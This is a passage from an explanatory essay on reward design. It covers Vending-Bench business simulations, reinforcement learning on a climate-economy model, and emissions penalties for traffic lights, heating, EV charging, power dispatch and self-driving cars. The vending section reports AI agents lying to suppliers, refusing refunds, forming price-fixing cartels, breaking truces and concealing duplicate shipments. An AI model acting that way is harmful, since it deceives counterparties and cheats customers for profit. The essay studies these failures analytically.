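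The year-end score has a horizon effect too. According to the prompt, unrealised profits do not count, so a can still in the machine on the last day adds nothing to the score. If a can costs $1 and sells for $2, stocking it raises expected profit only if the chance of selling it before the deadline is above one half. The best policy is therefore to let stock run down toward the end, although an owner planning a second year would want the machine full.

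Andon Labs gives the models the bank balance as a goal in the prompt but does not train them on it. The results therefore show what capable agents do when told to maximise profit, and are weaker evidence of what training on profit would produce. Still, the score has the same structure as a profit reward, and the harms it leaves out are easy to see.

### What agents did to suppliers, customers and rivals

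A lie to a supplier doesn't reduce the agent's profit unless the supplier finds out, and it can bring a discount. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal, exclusive customer, although it had been ordering from competitors, and won a 40% price cut. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a similar case. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, so these are unlikely to be memory errors.

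Customers have even less leverage, because each refund reduces the balance and refusing one lowers the score only if it loses sales. At the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.6 listed refund avoidance among its successful strategies. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, paid $8.54 in refunds across six competitive games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

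Those games are part of Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that it steered rivals toward expensive suppliers. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. It broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes other business simulations, in which Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so that it could control the competitor's supplies.

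The cartels were often short-lived. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which every agent paid $1.50 for a bottle of water. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. It took the customers, and Opus 5's sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

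A table of average balances shows how loosely such conduct relates to profit.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed cartels in every arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
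| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers |

A model that never lied earned the highest score, so a high profit does not require misconduct. Misconduct can still raise a particular agent's profit, as the 40% discount did. The score does not distinguish profit earned through misconduct from profit earned without it, and an owner who looked only at balances would have ranked GPT-6 Sol far above GPT-5.5.

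Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8 and fewer cartels than before, but also much lower earnings. The drop in earnings can't simply be attributed to honesty, because the model also made two mistakes that had little to do with telling the truth. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and it often left its machine mostly empty.

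### When a profit score favours doing almost nothing

When profit is the reward, an agent does better by acting than by doing nothing only if it can find profitable work. Most good models can do this in the simulated vending business. In December 2026, Andon Labs tried the same goal in the real world, and the results were much worse.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents must invent businesses and make as much profit as possible. Three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a website and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules prohibited cold outreach and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money.

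| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, having spent only $65 per business on advertising. Unless there were fixed charges, an agent that spent none of its $1,000 would have come first. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but ranked lower because it spent more to get them.

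The short deadline is partly responsible. Money spent on advertising or a website may take weeks to earn back, so a score taken after 77 hours counts the spending but misses the later sales, as with the wind farm of 2045. A longer run might have reversed the ranking, or it might have produced larger losses. If none of the businesses could ever have made a profit, spending little was the right decision, and an owner would have had no reason to want more activity.

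Caution can also reduce profit when profitable work exists. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported that Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2. The model identified the setting as a test and treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The benchmark does include dishonest suppliers, so some of its suspicions were correct, but the small orders still cost it money.

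Losing money may also make an agent behave worse. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) simulated small businesses run by AI agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. The pressure to recover losses changed which tools the agents chose, and the available ways to recover them were often harmful, such as activity on the dark web. An agent with a profit goal may therefore do something worse than stay idle when it has no profitable work.

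### Adding the missing prices

The obvious defence of profit rewards is that a designer can charge for harms that profit leaves out. The energy contest charged for carbon, and a Pigouvian tax charges real firms for the harm they cause. If Vending-Bench deducted $5 for every $3 refund an agent wrongly refused, paying the refund would be cheaper.

This works only as far as the designer can detect the harm. If a reviewer notices one wrongful refusal in ten, a $5 deduction costs the agent an average of $0.50 per refusal, and refusing remains profitable. The deduction would have to exceed $30 to change that. Even then, the agent could save money by making refusals harder to notice. These agents already use concealment. Grok 4.7, for example, wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

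A price is the wrong way to control some conduct anyway. Few owners want an agent that forms a cartel whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Here the defence relies on the law, which forbids price-fixing outright and so works like the factory's emissions budget rather than its emissions price.

The evidence from the simulations is mixed. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Another time it noted that the simulation had no explicit rule against coordinating prices, agreed to coordinate them, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. Andon Labs concluded that when the model behaved well, it seemed to do so out of fear of consequences. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved toward similar arrangements.

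But these simulations barely test the defence, because nobody enforced the rules. Agents could report each other to management, but management always sent the same noncommittal reply and never intervened. An agent that treats a law as a possible penalty would have learned that breaking it brought none. The agents also often suspected that the customers weren't real. A better test would fine some cartels and see whether the others stopped.

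Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the September tests, gives some reason for optimism. It considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time, even though it had the same goal and management was again absent. It still lied to suppliers and refused refunds, so its restraint about collusion did not extend to how it treated suppliers and customers.

Competition law also has trouble with high prices set without any agreement. The agents in Bichler and colleagues' experiments could keep prices up by watching each other's prices. The researchers avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific legal meaning. They argue that regulators need to examine not only the prompt and the model but also how a company deploys a pricing agent, including what market data it receives and how often it can change its price. A regulator who read only the prompt might find only an instruction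 to make money.

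## A climate policy simulation that charges the agent for acting

A reward can also penalize the agent for trying to prevent harm. Governments use subsidies and taxes to limit climate damage, but each policy is costly to introduce and maintain. Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, added a penalty for acting to a small simulation of the world's climate and economy. The agent receives no such penalty if it does nothing, but inaction eventually leads to disaster in the simulation.

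### The AYS model

The simulation uses the AYS model, described by Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*. It follows three quantities from year to year:

- **A** is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level. Fossil fuels add to it, and oceans, plants and soil absorb about 2% of it a year.
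- **Y** is the world's economic output. It grows by 3% a year, minus a loss that increases with A.
- **S** is the world's accumulated knowledge of renewable energy, measured in gigajoules (GJ). Producing renewable energy adds to it, and about 2% fades each year. More knowledge makes renewables cheaper and raises their share of the energy supply.

A run starts close to the present state of the world, with 240 gigatons of excess carbon, output of $70 trillion a year and 500 billion GJ of knowledge. Knowledge initially shrinks because renewable production adds about 7 billion GJ a year while 10 billion GJ are lost.

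Without intervention, the model always moves toward one of two end states. In the good one, excess carbon falls to zero while output and renewable knowledge grow without limit. In the bad one, the economy stagnates at about $48 trillion a year and runs entirely on fossil fuels, and 350 gigatons of excess carbon stay in the air.

The model also requires carbon to stay below 345 gigatons and output above $40 trillion, and crossing either limit ends a training run. The bad end state lies just beyond the carbon limit. An agent that does nothing from the usual starting point heads toward it and crosses the limit after about 22 years. Wolf and colleagues print the carbon limit as 600 gigatons, which would put the bad end state within the allowed range. The other papers on the model use 345, as does Wolf (2022), *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis that describes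 the same experiments in more detail.

Each year the agent chooses one of four actions:

| Action | Effect | Share of the year's reward kept under the policy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 100% |
| Subsidise renewables | Halves their cost relative to fossil fuels | 50% |
| Slow growth | Halves basic growth, from 3% to 1.5% | 50% |
| Both | Both effects | 25% |

At the start, subsidies double renewable production to about 14 billion GJ a year, so knowledge begins to grow. Slowing economic growth limits energy demand while renewables catch up. But climate damage already takes about 2 percentage points off economic growth, so slowing it further makes the economy shrink, and an agent that keeps slowing it for too long crosses the output limit instead.

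### Three rewards for the same task

The first reward gives the agent points each year for staying far from the limits. It rescales the three quantities to lie between 0 and 1, then takes the squared distance from the point where carbon and output are at their limits and renewable knowledge is zero. Wolf roughly estimates that the agent gets about 0.5 points a year near the start and 2 near the good end state.

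The second reward applies the policy cost by multiplying the year's distance reward by the share in the table. A year that would earn 2 points earns 1 if the agent subsidises renewables and 0.5 if it also slows growth. Wolf chose these shares for simplicity and suggests asking experts for better ones.

The third reward is sparse. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the good end state, loses 1 point for crossing a limit, and gets nothing otherwise.

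Wolf and colleagues trained four algorithms on each reward, with three random seeds and 500,000 simulated years per run. DQN and D3QN are forms of Q-learning that use a neural network. A2C and PPO directly adjust the probability of choosing each action. The thesis reports how often each algorithm reached the good end state:

| Algorithm | Distance | Distance with policy cost | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
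| DQN | 59% | 49% | 43% |
| D3QN | 65% | 57% | 24% |
| PPO | 60% | **0%** | 2% |
| A2C | 12% | **0%** | 0% |

These figures include the early episodes, when the agents had learned little. Success may also be impossible from some starting points. The starting values of carbon and output vary slightly, and even the trained agents crossed the carbon limit when both were high.

The policy cost had some of the effect Wolf wanted. Successful agents trained with it did nothing as often as they could, but they still acted early. Over the first 50 years, they chose both policies about 75% of the time and subsidies alone 25% of the time, the same mix as under the other two rewards. Once renewables were cheap enough, they stopped intervening, and the simulation reached the good end state without further action. Under the plain distance reward, which has no penalty for acting, agents often kept slowing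 growth long after they needed to.

### Why doing nothing still scores worse

A simplified calculation shows why the best policy is to act. Suppose every year is worth 1 point before the policy cost, and the discount factor is 0.99, as in Wolf's thesis. An endless run at full reward is then worth 100 points.

| Policy | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Do nothing and cross the carbon limit after 22 years | 19.8 |
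| Use both policies forever | 25.0 |
| Act for 50 years in the observed mix, then stop | **72.8** |

The idle agent gets its full reward for 22 years and nothing afterwards. The agent that acts for 50 years gets only about 31% of its reward during that time, but then gets the full reward for the rest of the run. Even receiving the largest penalty forever is slightly better than doing nothing. General side-effect penalties often treat inaction as a safe baseline, which would be a mistake here.

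The result depends on how much the agent values later years. *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on the same model with a discount factor of 0.96 and no policy cost. With that factor and the policy cost, doing nothing would score 14.8 in the simplified example and acting for 50 years would score 10.0. The actual reward rises as the world improves, which favours acting. If each year is worth 0.5 points for the first 50 years and 2 points after that, acting again scores higher, at 9.9 against 7.4.

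### Multiplying the reward or subtracting a charge

The policy cost multiplies the reward by a number between 0 and 1, so it can reduce a positive reward but can't make it negative. Even if the multiplier were 0, the agent would earn nothing during 50 years of acting and full reward afterward, for a total of 60.5 points, three times the score for doing nothing. In this example, then, no multiplier in that range makes inaction the best policy.

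A subtracted charge is different. If the designer deducts c points for each year of acting, the 50-year plan scores:

100 − 39.5c

The 39.5 is the discounted value of one point a year for 50 years. The plan scores 60.5 at c = 1, 21 at c = 2, and −18.5 at c = 3. Above the inaction threshold of about c = 2.03, the agent scores higher by letting the world cross the carbon limit, because crossing it also ends the charges.

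Multiplication has its own problems. If the agent had to give up its whole reward for more than about 160 years before it could stop acting, doing nothing would score higher than acting. Multiplication also fails to penalize acting unless the reward is positive. If a year is worth −4 points, halving it gives −2, so the agent gains by intervening even when there is no reason to.

The penalty for a policy also grows as the simulation gets closer to the good end state. With Wolf's estimates, a subsidy loses the agent 0.25 points near the start and 1 point near the good end state, though a real subsidy doesn't become four times as expensive because the climate has improved. Acting early therefore incurs a smaller penalty. But the agents acted just as early under the two rewards without this penalty, so it can't be the main reason for the timing.

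### Two algorithms that learned to do nothing

Wolf found that A2C and PPO learned to choose the null action every time under the policy cost, although DQN and D3QN found a much better policy. This is the third route to inaction, in which the reward favours useful work but training fails to find a policy that does it.

The policy cost makes this failure easy to fall into. An agent that picks among the four actions at random keeps an average of 56% of each year's reward, while an agent that does nothing keeps all of it. Each small shift toward inaction therefore immediately increases the reward. To discover that acting is better, the agent must choose actions that reduce its reward year after year until the world is safe enough to stop.

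Wolf blames a lack of exploration, because the setting that encourages exploration in A2C and PPO was very low. Wolf had also tuned the algorithms for the plain distance reward and did not retune them for the policy cost, which may have contributed.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) describes the same difficulty in climate models generally, where an agent may have to receive poor rewards for many years, for example from strict legislation, before anything improves. The paper recommends exploration methods that direct the agent toward what it is uncertain about. It reports no new experiments on the AYS model, and it lists the choice of reward as an open problem. A reward for reaching a chosen end state can express a complex goal, but it may hide important details of how the agent gets there.

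Strnad and colleagues also trained agents on a larger climate model. Partway through training, the agents often did nothing between years 20 and 60. This could look safe because the world stayed within its limits for decades, but carbon crossed its limit after year 100. The agents needed many more episodes to learn to act early enough.

### Staying within the limits forever

On the AYS model, Strnad and colleagues also tested a simpler reward of 1 point for every year within the limits. Some agents reached the good end state, but others settled into a fossil-fuel economy just inside both limits. These agents had to keep intervening to stay there, and they could no longer reach the good end state. The reward did not favor either outcome, since a year in each earned 1 point.

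A penalty for acting would hardly discourage the agent from holding carbon near 333 gigatons and output near $46 trillion, because according to the model's equations it can do so by slowing growth in one year out of ten. If each of those years lost half its reward, the agent would lose only 5% of its total reward. To make the good end state clearly better, the designer would have to reward it more, as the distance reward does.

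### When reaching the goal ends the reward

*Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) extended the model to several agents that share one atmosphere but each have their own economy and renewable knowledge. It dropped the policy cost and gave agents either the distance reward or a competing goal.

They found that a distance reward could discourage an agent from reaching the good end state, because the run and its yearly rewards end when the agent gets there. In some competitive runs, an agent with the distance reward could get more total reward by never reaching that state and only slowing the damage done by another agent, which was rewarded for maximising atmospheric carbon.

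Suppose a run can last 600 years and each year is worth 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that arrives after 100 years gets 100 points, while one that delays until the end gets 600. With a discount factor of 0.99, the scores are 63 and 100. Discounting alone therefore narrows the gap but doesn't remove the incentive to delay.

As with the wind farm of 2045, the remedy is to credit the agent for the years after the run ends. If each year in the good end state is worth 2 points, the total over an endless future is infinite without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, that future is worth 200 points on arrival, or about 73 at the start of the run if the agent arrives after 100 years. The agent then scores about 137 points overall, compared with 100 for delaying.

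Rudd-Jones and colleagues therefore counted discounted future rewards. Strnad and Wolf had already included a similar reward, but Wolf's agents still had a reason to delay. They slowed growth on the way to the good end state because the slower route kept them further from the carbon limit, which gave them a higher reward each year.

### Several agents sharing one atmosphere

When all the agents had the distance reward, they usually reached the good end state together, and groups of six and eight did so in more than 90% of runs after long training. A single agent trained with PPO succeeded in about 88% of runs, after 120 million simulated years instead of Wolf's 500,000. This shows that PPO can learn to reach the good end state in this model, but not whether an agent with the policy cost would also have succeeded with longer training.

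Competing rewards changed the outcome. When one agent had the distance reward and the other was rewarded only for economic output, they reached the good end state in about 7% of runs. The output-seeking agent consistently subsidised renewables, which helped its own economy, but the distance-rewarded agent could rarely limit emissions enough by itself. An agent rewarded for increasing atmospheric carbon cancelled out the distance-rewarded agent's efforts.

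Cooperation could fail even when both agents had the distance reward. When Rudd-Jones and colleagues reduced the damage that carbon did to one agent's economy, that agent earned more, but the pair reached the good end state less often. Like the owner of Pigou's smoky factory, that agent bore less of the damage from its own emissions, so it had less reason to cut them.

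## Traffic lights, heating and power supply: emissions penalties with a service to deliver

Traffic lights, heating systems and power stations provide a service, and an agent that runs one can often cut emissions by providing less of that service. Designers usually guard against this with a *service term*, the part of the reward that rises when the agent delivers what users need or falls when it fails to.

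### A junction trained to cut emissions

*Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control* (Schumacher, Adriano and Giese, 2023) trained agents to run the lights at one simulated junction, with the goal of minimising carbon dioxide emissions. Each episode lasts 3,600 seconds, and every 5 seconds the agent gives a green light to either north-south or west-east traffic. Changing direction takes two seconds of yellow. The agent observes the cars' positions and speeds. In the steadier of two traffic patterns, about 720 cars an hour arrive on each road, which is the most the junction can handle. In the other, traffic exceeds that level at its peak and queues build up for a while.

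The agents were deep Q-networks (DQN), one of the algorithms from the climate simulation. The researchers tried several rewards and recorded emissions under each.

| What the reward favours | Rank correlation between reward and emissions | Emissions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Lower emissions | −1.000 | Fairly high |
| Higher vehicle speed | −0.832 | Low |
| Shorter queues | −0.361 | Fairly high |
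| Less braking | **+0.505** | No reduction |
| Shorter queues and less braking | −0.893 | Lowest |

The rank correlation compares reward and emissions across every pair of training episodes. A value of −1 means that the episode with the higher reward always has lower emissions, which is true by definition for the emissions reward. The braking reward's value of +0.505 means that the episode with the higher reward also had higher emissions in about three pairs out of four.

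The agent trained directly on emissions improved only during the first episode, and it ended with higher emissions than the agent trained on vehicle speed.

### A wrong optimum and a failure to learn

The braking reward and the emissions reward failed for different reasons. Schumacher and colleagues call a reward *expressive* if higher-scoring episodes tend to have lower emissions, and *informative* if the agent trained on it gets close to the best score that any of their agents achieved on that reward.

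The braking reward does not capture the goal of reducing emissions. Agents scored better on it by doing something that raised emissions, so longer training would probably raise them further.

The emissions reward is perfectly expressive but not informative. The agent trained on speed had lower emissions than the agent trained on the emissions reward, so it would have scored higher on that reward. Like a hand-written policy that scores well, this proves that a better policy exists and that training did not find it.

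Schumacher and colleagues point out that emissions depend on many things the agent doesn't control. They also suggest that the agent settled too early on a policy that fitted only its first episode.

The short training may also have contributed, though the paper doesn't test this. A car pulling away from a light burns more fuel over the next few seconds than a car idling at red, so a green light raises emissions before it lowers them. DQN learns about delayed effects through a second copy of its network, which the agent updated every 10,000 decisions. A run lasted about 21,800 decisions, so the copy changed only twice. An agent trained this way can learn little about effects more than about 15 seconds ahead. Average speed, by contrast, starts to rise as soon as the light turns green. Delay can't be the whole explanation, though, because queues also start to shrink soon after a green light,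 and the queue reward did poorly too.

### Did the braking agent hold cars still?

A car waiting at a red light does not brake, so an agent could reduce braking by keeping cars stationary. It can't stop every car, because one direction always has a green light, but it can keep the lights unchanged. Traffic in one direction would then pass freely, while cars in the other would brake as they joined the queue and then wait with their engines running. If each waiting car took up 7.5 metres, a 250-metre road would fill in under three minutes, and after that no car on it would be moving or need to brake.

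Never changing the lights is a natural null action for this agent. It could score well on braking while leaving half the drivers stranded.

This would explain why reward and emissions rose together, but it is an inference, because Schumacher and colleagues report neither waiting times nor how often the lights changed. The braking reward also varied by more than 10% in the second half of training, so the agent may never have settled on one policy. A simple test would be to run the simulation with lights that never change and record both braking and emissions.

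Adding queue length gives the braking reward a service term, because the agent now loses points for keeping cars waiting:

reward = −(w₁ × queue length + w₂ × braking)

Both terms are penalties, but leaving the lights unchanged no longer scores well, because the queue penalty grows as cars pile up. The researchers tried nine pairs of weights and trained six agents on each. Equal weights gave the lowest emissions in both traffic patterns. When almost all the weight was on one term, the results were about as poor as with that term alone. Because one term measures queues and the other measures deceleration, equal weights may not give them the same influence.

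The same approach failed when it combined queues and speed. The trained agents had low emissions only when the weight on queues was zero or near zero, even though each term on its own had the right sort of correlation with emissions. Schumacher and colleagues say they cannot yet predict which combinations will work, so a designer has to train agents and measure their emissions.

### Heating: emissions against comfort

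Jeen, Abate and Cullen (2022), in *Low Emission Building Control with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, used a comfort range as the service term. Their agents controlled heating and cooling in three simulated buildings, two in Athens and one in Denmark. The reward at each step is:

reward = −φ × energy used × carbon intensity − sum of (degrees outside 19–24 °C)²

Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide the grid emits per unit of electricity. The sum covers every zone of the building, and φ is the weight on the emissions penalty. A zone at 17 °C loses 4 points and a zone at 10 °C loses 81. Without the comfort term, the best policy is to switch off the heating and cooling.

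Because the comfort penalty is squared, slight discomfort is barely penalized. A zone at 18.9 °C loses only 0.01 points. Suppose that in winter each degree of warmth adds k points to the emissions penalty. Letting the room cool to x degrees below 19 °C reduces the emissions penalty by kx points and adds x² points to the comfort penalty, so the best choice is x = k/2. With k = 1, the agent would keep the room at 18.5 °C. The best policy under this reward therefore usually keeps rooms a little too cold in winter, however small φ is.

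Some agents went much further. These are the results for one of the Athens buildings over a year:

| Controller | Emissions (tons) | Days outside 19–24 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat rules | 68.09 | 2.47% |
| PPO | 48.80 | 48.49% |
| SAC | 48.80 | 0% |
| PEARL | 46.67 | 0.55% |

SAC (soft actor-critic) is another standard learning algorithm. PEARL, Jeen and colleagues' own method, learns a model of the building and uses it to plan. They write that some of the standard algorithms achieved low emissions by shutting off equipment and making the building uncomfortable.

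The reward did not favour this. PPO and SAC had the same average emissions, but PPO's average score was about 24 times as far below zero because of the discomfort. The fault was again in the learning, as these agents started untrained and had only one year in the building. In Denmark, PPO missed the comfort range on about half of all days and still emitted as much as PEARL, which never missed it.

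The comfort term also applies whether or not anyone is in the building, so an agent would lose points for letting empty offices cool overnight.

### Car charging: a penalty for leaving drivers short

Ou, Razzaque and colleagues (2026), in *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction*, simulated a workplace car park with 25 chargers. The agent can charge the cars or send power from their batteries back to the grid. Every 15 minutes it receives:

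reward = −50 × kWh sent back − 5 × kg of CO₂ − 50 × max(0, 0.8 − satisfaction)

Satisfaction is the average, over all cars, of the charge at departure divided by the charge the driver wanted. Without the last term, charging nothing scores zero, the highest possible score. Charging entirely from on-site solar or wind power also scores zero, so the agent would have no incentive to do that instead of nothing.

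Ou and colleagues set the satisfaction weight to 50, equal to the weight on power sent back, so that the agent could not gain by sacrificing drivers' needs. Whether 50 is large enough depends on the grid's emissions. Suppose a driver wants 40 kWh in the battery, and the agent is deciding whether to add the last 10 kWh needed to reach 80%. Those 10 kWh raise satisfaction by 0.25, which is worth 12.5 points if the shortfall counts once, when the car leaves. On a grid that emits 0.2 kg per kWh, charging loses 10 points, so the agent gains by charging. At 0.5 kg per kWh, charging loses 25 points, and the agent scores higher by leaving the driver short. If the shortfall counted in several steps, charging would be worthwhile on a dirtier grid too.

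Removing the service term cut satisfaction from 53.75% to 29.11% in a scenario with 50% solar power. Even with the term, average satisfaction in the main tests was only 49% to 56%, far below the 80% target. The size of the weight can't fully explain this shortfall, because satisfaction was only 52% with 50% wind power, where charging every car on arrival would have emitted just 0.03 kg of carbon dioxide.

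A comparison with two simple rules suggests that learning failed. The last column shows the result of applying the printed formula, excluding the satisfaction penalty, to the reported daily averages without renewable power.

| Policy | CO₂ (kg) | Satisfaction | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge at full power on arrival | 142.88 | 99.5% | 714 |
| Charge as late as possible | 65.00 | 83.7% | 325 |
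| Trained agent | 67.62 | 55.6% | 16,845 |

Nearly all the trained agent's loss comes from sending about 330 kWh a day back to the grid at 50 points per kWh. An agent that did nothing would lose at most 40 points in each of the day's 96 steps, or 3,840 in total. By this formula, the trained agent scored worse than doing nothing, and both simple rules scored far better. A designer can therefore learn little from its poor service about what the best policy under this reward would do.

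The trained agent's one advantage over late charging was that it overloaded the site's transformer by only 0.52 kWh, compared with about 126 kWh. The reward has no term for overloads, so this was a by-product of how the agent charged.

### Power supply: a price on unserved demand

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, present nine simulated planning problems from industry. In one of them, an agent runs five generators for a day and decides each hour which to switch on and how much each should produce. Its reward is:

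reward = −(generation cost + start-up and shutdown costs + C × unserved demand + R × missing reserve)

Reserve is the spare capacity that running generators can provide at short notice. C and R are the charges per unit of unserved demand and missing reserve, respectively. The generation cost is in money and doesn't include emissions, but an emissions price could be added to it.

If the designer removed only the charge for unserved demand, the agent could still have a reason to keep generators on, because generators that are off provide no reserve. If R is high enough, the best policy would be to run them at low output and hold most of their capacity in reserve. If the designer removed the reserve charge as well, generating nothing would be cheapest, apart from the one-off cost of shutting down.

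C also has to be high enough. The cost of producing p units is ap² + bp + c, so one more unit costs about 2ap + b. The agent gains by producing more only while that is below C. Take a single generator with a = 0.1 and b = 20, and ignore reserve and start-up costs. If C is 60, the agent produces 200 units:

2 × 0.1 × 200 + 20 = 60

If demand is 250, the other 50 units go unserved. If the designer then adds an emissions charge of 20 per unit, the best output falls to 100, and 150 units go unserved. To restore full supply, the designer would have to raise C to 90. A charge for unserved demand that works well can therefore lead to blackouts if the price of emissions rises.

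In another problem in the collection, the agent decides where to build generators and power lines. Its reward is minus the construction cost, so building nothing earns the highest possible reward, zero. Ramanujam and colleagues handle demand differently here, counting unmet demand as a separate cost with its own limit, much like the factory's emissions budget. An algorithm that ignored this limit would learn to build nothing.

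### The weight is still a choice

These rewards have a common form:

reward = −λ × emissions − μ × unmet need

Here μ is the weight on service. If a policy reduces unmet need by S and adds E to emissions, compared with doing nothing, the general formula for the inaction threshold becomes:

λ* = μ × the largest available value of S/E

Doubling μ doubles the threshold but doesn't remove it. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which policy is best, so raising both tenfold leaves the best policy unchanged.

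The ratio had a large effect in the charging study. With 25% of the energy from wind and solar, the agent emitted 25.47 kg at the chosen emissions weight of 5. At a weight of 1 it emitted 49.38 kg, about the same as the 48.75 kg with no emissions penalty. A weight of 10 cut emissions further in some scenarios, but usually with lower satisfaction or less stable transformer loads. Ou and colleagues chose 5 as the best balance, which is partly a judgment about how much inconvenience to drivers is acceptable. Jeen and colleagues used the same balance between emissions and comfort throughout, so they didn't measure how much colder the buildings would get with a heavier emissions penalty.

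Market prices can make the choice less arbitrary. In SafeOR-Gym's chemical plant problems, each unit of unmet demand costs the agent 1.5 times the product's price. The agent also loses the revenue, so a missed sale costs it 2.5 times the price. Comfort and waiting time have no market price, so someone has to decide what they are worth.

A reward can also set a minimum level of service, as the charging and heating rewards do, but the agent then has little reason to exceed it. Once average satisfaction reaches 80%, the charging agent gains nothing by charging the cars further, even when the power is clean.

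## Self-driving cars and walking robots that score best by standing still

A parked car never crashes, and a robot that stands still uses almost no energy. Standing still therefore scores highest under some rewards that penalise crashes or energy use. Under others, driving or walking would score higher, but training still produces a policy that stands still.

### Checking a driving reward by hand

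In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) propose eight simple checks for finding flaws in a reward function. They applied the checks to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, examining ten of them closely, and found that flaws were nearly universal.

A designer can check a reward function by adding up the reward for each of three trips: one where the car reaches its destination, one where it stays parked, and one where it drives part of the way and crashes. Nearly everyone would rank the trips in that order, from best to worst, so the totals should follow the same order. Several of the published reward functions gave the crash a higher total than staying parked.

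A reward from *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how this can happen. At each step, a simulated car earns points equal to its speed, and it loses 100 points for each collision. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so the total is:

reward = distance travelled − 100 × collisions

Suppose that distance is in metres, the trip is 1 km long, and a crash halfway ends it. (In the original simulation, the car restarts from a safe position after a crash.) Completing the trip scores 1,000, and staying parked scores 0. Crashing halfway scores 500 − 100 = 400, so crashing scores higher than staying parked.

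Another check finds the crash risk at which driving and staying parked score the same. If G is the total reward for a trip and p is the probability of a crash, that happens when:

p × G(crash) + (1 − p) × G(completed) = G(parked)

Solving for p gives:

p = (G(completed) − G(parked)) / (G(completed) − G(crash))

Staying parked scores higher than driving once the crash risk exceeds p, so p is the inaction threshold expressed as a crash risk instead of a penalty weight. The table applies the formula to the 1 km trip.

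| Crash penalty | Completed trip | Crash halfway | Break-even crash risk | Distance per crash at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 400 | None | None |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | −9,500 | 9.5% | 10 km |
| 800 million | 1,000 | about −800 million | 1 in 800,000 | 800,000 km |

At a penalty of 100 there is no break-even risk, because even a certain crash scores better than parking. The break-even risk in the last row is close to that of human drivers in the United States, where police record roughly one crash per 800,000 km. Knox and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for the published rewards. Even the most cautious reward they could do the calculation for would score driving above parking at a crash rate far higher than their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

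This doesn't mean that a trained car would crash that often. Each crash incurs the penalty, so a car that can drive more safely without covering less distance will score higher by doing so. But when safer driving is slower, a car with a penalty of 100 scores higher by speeding up whenever the extra speed adds more than 100 metres for each extra crash.

### A penalty for beginners and a penalty for experts

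A much larger penalty, the obvious solution, makes it harder for the car to learn to drive. Suppose an untrained car crashes every 50 metres. Even with a penalty of only 100 points per crash, it earns 50 points but loses 100 every 50 metres, so it would do better to stay parked. A fixed penalty can't both make driving worthwhile for this beginner and keep the car parked until it drives as safely as people do, because the first requires a penalty below 50 points and the second requires one of around 800 million.

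A large crash penalty can rank fully trained cars correctly and still be a poor reward to learn from. It matches what people want on the road, where a car that crashes every 50 metres shouldn't be driving. But crashes in a simulator hurt nobody, and the car needs the practice.

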